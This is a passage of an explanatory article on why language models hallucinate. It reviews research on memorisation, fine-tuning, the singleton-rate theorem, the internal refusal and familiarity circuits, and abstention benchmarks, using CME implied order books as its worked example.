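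This suggests that a model could do well on the derivable claims about implied orders with almost no training text on the subject. It can learn how to subtract one price from another from the many pages on accounting or retail. The implied quantity is the smaller of two quantities, just as the number of sandwiches one can make depends on whether the bread or the cheese runs out first. A model that combines these methods could calculate an implied offer correctly without having been trained on CME's example.

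The documented claims are different because they cannot be inferred from related pages. A thousand explanations of order matching would not establish that CME publishes two implied levels, or that an ordinary order trades before an implied one at the same price. If the model retained too little of the relevant CME page, it cannot reconstruct the page's contents from its other training material.

This application is inferred from Ruis and colleagues' results. They studied only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%. They did not test whether a model can combine several common procedures into an unfamiliar one. A procedure can also depend on a convention, such as the way CME quotes Treasury spreads.

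### When a familiar subject supplies the details

Interference occurs when common material displaces or distorts rarer material. According to Badhe and colleagues, this can happen during training because a model can often reduce its prediction error by favouring a generic continuation over a rare correct one. It might, for example, describe someone born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant even if its training text said otherwise. They also cite theoretical work in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the overlap most damages the rarest ones.

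Models' answers show some evidence of this. Mallen and colleagues found that when a type of question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Li also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025) on "knowledge overshadowing", in which popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge and the rate of hallucination rises with the logarithm of popularity.

The obvious source of interference for implied orders is the ordinary order book for shares. Far more people write about share trading, and in many share markets, orders at the same price trade in order of arrival. A model that retains only a little about CME's rule could easily apply the share-market rule to implied orders. The constructed answer about futures made this mistake when it placed the implied order in the queue by arrival time. None of these studies tested order books, so this explanation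 is also an inference.

Li's results are a reason not to assume that wrong answers always come from a better-known related fact. When Li compared successive GPT-5 versions on rare facts, the score for giving the same wrong answer was below 0.10 each time. If the same popular fact had supplied the answer in each version, they should have agreed more often. But many of Li's questions ask for details such as a founding year, which have many plausible wrong answers, whereas a queue has only a few plausible rules. A direct test would ask several models about rules that differ between futures and shares, then count how many wrong answers match the rule for shares.

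### Whether fine-tuning can add the missing facts

An obvious remedy is to train the model further on the missing material. Companies often use this technique, called fine-tuning, to adapt a general model to their own documents. Porwal, Sai Prasath S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, tried it with the documentation of Lamini, a programming library. They trained Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, in four passes through 1,260 questions and answers, adjusting only 1.16% of the parameters.

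The model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, although nearly half of those answers included unnecessary details. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The researchers then examined 39 Lamini function and parameter names that the model was unlikely to have encountered before. For 23 of them, such as `add_data`, the purpose was clear from the name. The other 16, such as `test_cache`, were less informative.

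The model correctly described 20 of the 23 items with informative names and 3 of the 16 with uncommon ones. For the items it had described correctly, the researchers then described the task and asked for the name. The model retrieved 9 of the 20 informative names and none of the 3 uncommon ones, the study's headline result of 0%. When it had to choose from a list of similar names, it picked the right one in 1 of the 9 remaining cases. It had apparently learned to interpret plausible names more than to remember the actual ones.

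The 0% figure is weak evidence because it rests on three items. A model that retrieved uncommon names as often as informative ones, 45% of the time, would still miss all three about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The difference in the first test, 3 of 16 compared with 20 of 23, is more convincing. But the model was small and old, and the researchers used machine-generated descriptions as the reference answers. The training was also brief. A function that appeared in five question-and-answer pairs would have had 20 exposures after four passes, well below the 100 in Allen-Zhu and Li's lowest setting. The experiment shows that a small fine-tuning run can fail to teach new facts, but leaves open whether a longer run on a larger model would fail too.

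Fine-tuning is better at teaching a model to use facts it already stores than at adding new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on varied biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. The models could then answer questions about the other half, whose details they had learned in pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what their models had stored about the old ones. They also found that models made overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data as soon as they began to learn about the people in it. An exchange that wanted to teach a model its matching rules would therefore probably need to write each rule in many different ways, then check that the model could still answer questions it had answered correctly before.

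## Why next-word prediction fills gaps with plausible detail

Poor storage explains why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one. A model that retained nothing about CME's implied price levels could reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (OpenAI preprint, September 2025; *Nature*, 2026) argue that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even when the training text contains no errors.

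A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by repeating random passages from an error-free collection, but it would then be bad at predicting new text. A model whose probabilities exactly matched those of the text would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training data. The proof therefore has to show that a model makes errors when it learns to predict well from a limited amount of text.

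### Generating and recognising valid text

The argument starts from the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. A model that produces only correct birthdays must in effect have rejected the incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a test called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each item as valid or invalid. Half of the items come from the error-free training text, and the other half are plausible errors drawn uniformly at random.

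Any language model can serve as this classifier, and nobody needs to ask it the question in words. One looks up the probability that the model gives to an item and labels the item valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. When there are many questions, |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any one question, and |E| is the smallest number of errors for any one question.

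Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore labels every date invalid, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. The correct date and "I don't know" both count as valid responses, so |V| is 2. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

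### The proof in steps

The proof counts the classifier's mistakes above and below the threshold separately.

1. A false statement above the threshold gets the label "valid", which is a mistake. False statements share half of the test equally, so this one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates the statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Errors of this kind are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test results.
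2. A true statement below the threshold gets the label "invalid", which is also a mistake. True statements appear in the test at half their rate in the training text. Twice the rate of these mistakes is therefore the share of the training text that lies below the threshold.
3. A calibrated model generates text below the threshold about as often as the training text contains it. The two shares differ by δ.
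4. Little of what the model generates there can be true. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all of them together have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold is false.
5. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

Language models fill gaps with plausible detail because their training text contains many specific statements that they can't distinguish from false ones. To match how often such statements occur, a model has to produce statements of the same kind, and most of those it could produce are false.

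The argument depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this. Suppose 70% of the training text lies above the threshold, but only 60% of the model's output does. Raising every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1, would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining keeps adjusting the weights as long as such improvements are available, so a sufficiently flexible model should end up with δ near zero. This is a weak form of calibration, since it compares the model with the text at only one threshold, and even the uninformed birthday model satisfies it.

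The proof applies whether or not the model produces one word at a time. As OpenAI points out in its preprint, any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-word probabilities. The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, which developers usually do through next-word prediction.

### The singleton-rate theorem

Kalai and colleagues then apply the result to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In their model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of options and independently of the answers to other questions. Birthdays roughly fit this model. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that are answered exactly once in the data, divided by N.

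The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training data leave out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in an observer's notebook belong to species recorded only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, if the singleton rate is 0.20, about 20% of new examples would answer questions whose answers are not in the training data.

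The correct answers to those questions cannot have affected training, so one can imagine someone drawing them at random after training has finished. On average, the classifier then does no better than a coin toss. Its misclassification rate on these questions is 1/2, which the factor of 2 in the general theorem turns into an error rate of about 1. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate over all questions satisfies:

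err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **err** is the rate of false answers when questions arrive with the same frequencies as in the training data.
- **sr** is the singleton rate.
- **2/min|E|** is the number of valid responses to a question (the correct answer and "I don't know") divided by the smallest number of wrong options that any question has.
- **(35 + 6 ln N)/√N** allows for chance in which examples the training data happen to include. It shrinks as N grows, and ln is the natural logarithm.
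- **δ** is the miscalibration.

Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 0.20 and δ near zero. Each question has 364 wrong options, and the natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42:

2/364 ≈ 0.005

(35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 ≈ 0.015

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 ≈ 0.18

The pretrained model would therefore give false answers to at least 18% of these questions. This bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, or about 0.20 here. That model memorises every answer in its training data. If the data doesn't answer a question, the model abstains as often as people do on that question and otherwise picks a possible answer at random.

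This second model shows that the theorem does not depend on forgetting. Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the proof, the errors come from birthdays that the training data never gave, not from those it gave once, which only indicate how many are missing. If a real model also forgets facts that appeared once, its error rate will be higher.

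Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not fully prevent invented answers. People usually write about things they know, so a model may be unable to answer a question that most writers could. If it copies how often those writers say they don't know, it will answer too often.

### Why one small specialty falls outside the theorem

The theorem needs a very large number of examples. With the same singleton rate and number of options, and δ still at zero, the bound changes with N as follows:

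| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | −2.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |

An error rate can't be negative, so a lower bound of −2.22 excludes no possible error rate. The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. Even if every example answered a different question, so that the singleton rate was 1, it would take about 8,000 examples to raise the bound above zero. The public text on implied orders probably contains far fewer separate statements of fact than that.

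The bound can also become uninformative when a question has few wrong options. If there were only three plausible wrong rules for where an implied order stands in the queue, the second term would be 2/3, which is larger than a singleton rate of 0.20 however many examples there are. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether implied bids trade against implied offers at CME, the term would be 2. Because the formula uses the smallest number of wrong options for any question, one such question is enough to make the bound uninformative for the whole collection.

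Applying the theorem to implied orders is therefore an analogy, not a proof. A model that has learned how exchange rules are usually worded, but not CME's number of price levels, is in a similar position to one completing a sentence about an unknown birthday. This makes an invented number likely, but the theorem doesn't quantify how likely. An empty bound also doesn't mean the model will answer correctly.

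### Models that represent the subject poorly

A model can also make errors about facts that its training data cover well. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these to a poor model, meaning one whose design cannot represent the subject or whose training has left it with a bad fit. If even the best model of a certain design misclassifies a share *opt* of the Is-It-Valid items, then every model of that design has an error rate of at least:

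err ≥ 2 × opt − max|V|/min|E| − δ

A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model cannot tell the sentences apart. If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time, no matter how many examples it has processed.

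Letter counting causes a similar problem in newer models. OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model always answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Since the two models probably had similar training data, the difference suggests that the error came from how DeepSeek-V3 handled the task.

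This explanation accounts for invented citations better than the singleton rate does. Authors publicise their work, so even a paper that nobody cites often appears on a personal website, a CV and several indexes. Publications should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet invented references became one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be poor representation of the titles. The low singleton rate is inferred from how academics behave rather than counted. But invented references have nearly disappeared from newer models, which is consistent with a fault that better models can correct, although web search could also have contributed.

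The arbitrary-facts theorem doesn't apply to claims about implied orders that can be derived from a rule. The theorem assumes that the answer to one question gives no information about the next, but the rule for implied quantities is the same whatever the numbers. If a model adds the two quantities instead of taking the smaller one, as the constructed answer did, it has failed to represent or apply the rule, and more examples of the calculation might not help.

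OpenAI's preprint lists several other causes of error. A model can repeat errors in its training text, such as when some sources on implied orders confuse bids with offers. Questions may also differ from anything in the training data, or require a calculation that no computer could complete in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong code.

### The earlier theorem and an experimental test

The singleton-rate theorem extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which considers a model that generates text without a question and cannot abstain. Their example is a post saying that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A model that helpfully suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" on a phone keyboard would produce nearly all false posts if it wrote them in full, because there are far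 more possible lunches than actual ones. If half of the lunch posts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

Kalai and Vempala's bound, which also holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the singleton rate without questions or abstentions, and n is the number of training documents. Because of the large multiplier, the bound is useful only when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. With one true birthday for every 364 false ones, the third term alone is about 0.82. The later theorem replaces that term with 2/364, so its bound is useful for birthdays as well as lunches.

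Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it, so the 50% rate is consistent with the theorem.

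Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. Lower monofact rates again led to less hallucination. To make the models overconfident, they also repeated some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%, while accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the idea that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. However, in the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

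Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely confirming their account. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, so Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the bound. Because of this variation, and because the models were small and old, the results don't show how much a large commercial model would hallucinate at a given singleton rate. The two people who proved the earlier theorem both reviewed the paper for the journal.

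### Objections to the assumptions

The singleton-rate theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer and one way to write it. PGGB has at least two correct expansions, and an exchange's matching rule can be worded in many ways. The general theorem allows several valid responses, so these cases are a problem only for the singleton-rate theorem. On differences in wording, Kalai and colleagues reply that one can specify a format, such as day and month, and that allowing more wordings might lead to even more hallucination. They count a long answer, such as a biography, as an error if it contains any falsehood, and acknowledge that this ignores the number and severity of errors. Their analysis also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user did not mention, such as whether "phone" means a mobile or a landline.

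The assumption of calibration is questionable for the chatbots people use. OpenAI reproduces measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. These measurements are only indirect evidence, because choosing from listed options is different from writing an answer. If the calibration error δ is large, the theorem guarantees very little. The researchers accept this and apply their bounds to pretrained models, before post-training. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure of calibration, which compares the meanings of statements rather than individual words, is impractical to compute for many models.

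Independence is the least realistic assumption for a technical specialty. Both CME and ICE rank ordinary orders ahead of implied orders at the same price, so knowing one exchange's rule improves a guess about the other's. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about people who eat the same lunch every day, whose habits a model could learn. They also accept that real documents contain several related facts, which might reduce hallucination below their bound. They respond with a more general version of the theorem that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but the bound weakens as the differences grow.

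*Innovation* (2026) examines how much these assumptions matter. It separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim that it does so at about the rate of unseen facts. Even if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the predicted rate still has an error term that grows with the number of training documents relative to the number of unseen statements. Removing that dependence requires a further assumption about how often the unseen facts would appear. The predicted rate is therefore only as reliable as these assumptions, which nobody can fully check for a real subject.

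### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's preprint says it is inevitable only for pretrained models, and describes a simple system that never hallucinates, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The system can answer questions in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a system would be badly calibrated as a predictor of ordinary text. Post-training can likewise reduce hallucination by moving a model away from calibrated prediction.

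Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2024) define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and the correct output of a computable function, and prove that no language model can match the correct output for every possible input. The disagreement seems to come mainly from definitions. If the correct output is a number, "I don't know" would presumably count as a hallucination for Xu and colleagues, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. A system that can't answer every question correctly can therefore still avoid stating falsehoods.

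However, avoiding falsehoods limits what a system can do. The database-and-calculator system, for example, cannot write a letter or explain an unfamiliar contract. OpenAI's preprint cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. In practice, the important question is how much useful output a model must give up to avoid most hallucinations.

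Whether a language model fills a gap with invented detail depends on how well it can tell which details it may generate. Kalai and Vempala compare an invented book title with the inequality 17 < 124,398. Both may be new, but anyone can write a new inequality and check that it is true, whereas a book title is real only if the book exists. They think language models may be able to represent this difference. A model that could would still calculate an implied price it had never encountered, but would abstain when asked for an exchange rule it didn't know.

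## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs to detect when it doesn't know the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found early evidence that models can do this to some extent. They trained models to predict their own probability of answering a question correctly, without referring to any particular answer. The predictions were informative and partly carried over to new kinds of task, but they were less well calibrated there. A model could therefore have a useful sense of its limits in general trivia and still misjudge them in an unfamiliar field.

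Researchers also look for this information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether a question is answerable. Unlike a request to state confidence in words, a probe can detect a signal that never affects the reply, so detecting a signal does not show that the model will act on it.

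### Familiar names and the default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, and found that it declines to answer factual questions by default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about something the model knows activates a group of features (patterns of activation associated with a concept) that suppress the default refusal, so the model answers.

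In a diagram in Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude*, a "known answer" feature suppresses the model's refusal to answer when a question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The refusal remains in place when the question is about Michael Batkin, whom the model doesn't recognise.

The researchers then changed the activations directly. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude at first declined to answer a question about Batkin, a made-up person, but began to hallucinate about him after the researchers injected signals that suggested familiarity. The injection added no knowledge of Batkin, so this is good evidence that the familiarity signal helps determine whether the model answers.

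The mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact being asked for. For example, it may have processed thousands of pages about a famous scientist, none of which named the scientist's first school. The familiar name still suppresses the refusal, so the model has to name some school. VentureBeat points out that this could explain why a model gives wrong answers about well-known people but declines to answer questions about obscure ones.

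Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded to entities the model could recall facts about, and others to entities it could not. The researchers could strengthen these features to make the model refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes for unknown ones.

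According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ferrando and colleagues tested only English and found that recognition peaked at the ninth layer of the network. The post's follow-up in several languages found shared entity features across layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet the intervention still worked. This is an informal result from one small model, but it suggests that the features reflect whether the model recognises something, even if what it has learned about it is false.

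### When the signal does not change the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer unanswerable questions even though their activations contain evidence that they should abstain. They measured a model's preference just before it produced the first token of its reply. Some tokens begin a phrase such as "Insufficient evidence" or "Don't know", and the researchers treated all the others as the start of an answer:

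margin = highest score of any token that starts an answer − highest score of any token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means that the model's best answering token is more probable than its best abstaining token. Each additional point multiplies the ratio between their probabilities by about 2.7. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable as the abstaining token.

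The study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The first contains questions with no definitive answer, the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases.

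In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and datasets, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had a real but imperfect signal of whether a question was answerable. But 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

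To find where this preference arises, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, and to each MLP sublayer, which processes each position separately. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. If a gate resisted the pressure, its component mattered to the decision. These components made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each network, with a median of 5.2%.

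Components that favour answering were more common in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining came later. Even when a model abstained, the running total of contributions favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the network. The later contributions towards abstaining were often too small to reverse that total.

Interventions supported this description but also complicated it. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers. By contrast, amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions. But when the researchers removed the answering components, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often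 than from answering to abstaining. Those components evidently help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as pushing it towards answering.

The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict from the circuit's activations whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the model's own margin, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. When trained on randomly chosen components instead, the same kind of classifier did no better than the margin. HaMI, an existing probe that uses a larger set of activations, averaged about 79%. Most of the gain is therefore possible without locating the circuit, which adds only about two percentage points.

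The advantage over the sign of the margin is less reliable on new material. On two datasets that neither method had been trained on, the circuit classifier beat the sign of the margin in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but HaMI did worse than the margin in 8 of them. Neither dataset covers a technical specialty, so these results don't show how well either method would work on exchange rules.

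Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their study also leaves out incorrect answers to answerable questions. A question about the number of implied price levels at CME has a definite answer, but the model may not know it. A probe trained on unanswerable questions might learn to recognise signs such as a reference to the distant future, which would not help it detect that the model doesn't know an exchange rule.

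### Fabricated works and obscure real ones

Bang and colleagues' test has the advantage that its subjects, such as the Storyhouse bookshop, don't exist, so any description of them must be invented. It is less clear whether a model that abstains on fabricated subjects will also abstain on obscure real ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLUHARD* with 350 short questions, separate from their main benchmark of long, cited answers.

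Of these questions, 200 were about art and research, with 50 in each field about fabricated items and 50 about real but obscure ones. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Questions about real and fabricated items used the same templates. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which does not exist. The other 150 questions, on geography, history and science, did not separate extremely obscure facts from fabricated ones.

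Models abstained more often on the fabricated artworks and papers and struggled more with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a fabricated title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often leaves some. That trace may be enough to make a guess worthwhile but not enough to supply the answer. This explanation fits the familiarity mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the experiment did not examine activations.

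The gap could have other causes. Invented titles may sound different from real ones, although the researchers argue that the shared templates leave the type of knowledge as the only difference. For example, "Lost Meridian" could resemble the phrases that language models produce. It is also partly appropriate for a model to abstain less often on real items, since it may be able to answer some of them correctly.

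In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They created more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities by recombining parts of real ones. For instance, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then swapped it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any invention that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They then compared how often models abstained when asked about the remaining inventions, rare real concepts and common real concepts.

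Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on nonexistent concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.755), but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use nonexistent concepts in place of rare ones to study how models behave.

| | Fan and colleagues | Jung and Gonen |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure real items | Artworks in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations | Terms and entities with no more than 15 matches in the text collection |
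| Fabricated items | Invented artworks and paper titles | Recombined parts of real terms and names |
| Questions | A detail such as the creator, year or journal | Existence, meaning, date or place |
| Models | Recent models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek | Seven open models with 7 billion to 12 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Result | Models abstained more on fabricated items | Abstention rates on nonexistent and rare concepts rose and fell together |

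These results are compatible, because a correlation does not measure a difference in level. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about nonexistent concepts, and on 50%, 30% and 10% of questions about rare ones. The correlation between the two rates is 1, yet every model abstains 40 percentage points less often on the rare concepts. A benchmark of fabricated terms could therefore rank models correctly by caution but overstate how safe they all are on obscure real subjects.

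The designs differ in other ways that could matter. For example, someone can often work out the meaning of a rare medical term from its parts, but can't work out the identifier of a little-cited paper that way. To measure the gap in general, researchers would have to give the same models matched questions about both kinds of item and report the rates.

*PHANTOMBENCH* also shows that models can often reject an invented term when asked whether it exists, but do not reliably check for themselves when a question assumes that it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain in 2.8% of cases when asked whether a term existed, and in 35.0% when asked what it meant. The rate was 2.3% for questions about dates and 15.8% for questions about places. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model, the rate rose from 4.1% for existence to 54.8% for meaning at its low reasoning setting.

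Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably helped. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained invented terms in 26% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 51%. SaulLM, a legal model, failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. MedGemma, a medical model, did better than its general counterpart, failing to abstain 47% of the time instead of 90%. Specialist training can evidently make a field's vocabulary more familiar to a model without teaching it which combinations of words are real terms.

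A reply that declines to answer can still contain an invention. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 contained false claims about related concepts. A reply might include a statement that the model has no record of a term, followed by a confident description of something similar that doesn't exist either.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects in Fan and colleagues' experiment. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often. The difference may reflect how the developers trained each model as much as how well it detects missing knowledge.

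### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

Some wrong answers would remain even if a model detected every missing fact. Calderon and colleagues found facts that models had stored but could not recall. A model can also recall a fact when asked about it directly, then fail to use it to answer a larger question.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short description that fitted both people, then a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a question might ask whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The correct answer is Fermi, but a model could choose Einstein because he is so strongly associated with special relativity.

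The researchers also asked two questions about each decisive fact, one for each scientist, to check whether a model that chose the wrong person had the relevant facts. Web search was off throughout.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices with both facts known | With one known | With neither known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 61% | 38% | 1% |
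| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 53% | 44% | 3% |

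Hu and colleagues emphasise that models rarely lacked both facts. But lacking one may be enough to cause a wrong choice, so missing knowledge could have contributed to 20% to 64% of the errors. The other 36–80% are better evidence that models failed to use knowledge they had. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

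A simple preference for the more famous person does not explain these errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions, yet every configuration made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. The researchers attribute the errors to specific associations, such as the one between a person and an award, and propose that a common association can outweigh a decisive but rarer one. However, they infer this from the models' answers and did not trace it inside the network.

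The same distinction applies to implied orders. A model might answer correctly, when asked directly, that implied quantity in CME futures has no time priority, but then queue an implied order by arrival time in a worked example. Abstaining would be the wrong remedy, because the model could recall the rule and the usual association between order books and arrival time would have displaced it. If the model also gets the direct question wrong, the rule may be missing or merely hard to recall, and abstaining would be appropriate until the model could retrieve it.

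### Why implied order books may be a hard case

None of these studies asked about implied orders, so applying their findings here is an inference. The main reason for concern is that questions about implied orders use familiar words to ask about unfamiliar rules. A question about Michael Batkin contains a name that the model has not learned to recognise, whereas a question about how many implied price levels CME publishes contains only common financial words and the name of a very well-known exchange. If these familiar words suppress the default refusal as a familiar name does, the model will give a number whether or not it has learned the correct one.

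However, the mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 concern entities, and an exchange rule is not one. Nobody has shown that the features for recognising Michael Jordan have an equivalent for a phrase such as "implied order book". *PHANTOMBENCH* gives some indirect support for doubting that they do, because its invented terms also combine familiar words and models often explained them anyway.

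Checking whether the subject exists would not help either. A model that correctly confirms that CME has implied orders may still lack the rule that decides which of them trades first. Jung and Gonen observed that web search often leads commercial chatbots to abstain on invented terms, probably because the search finds no matches. A search for order books at CME would find many pages, including some that explain the general idea without giving the rule.

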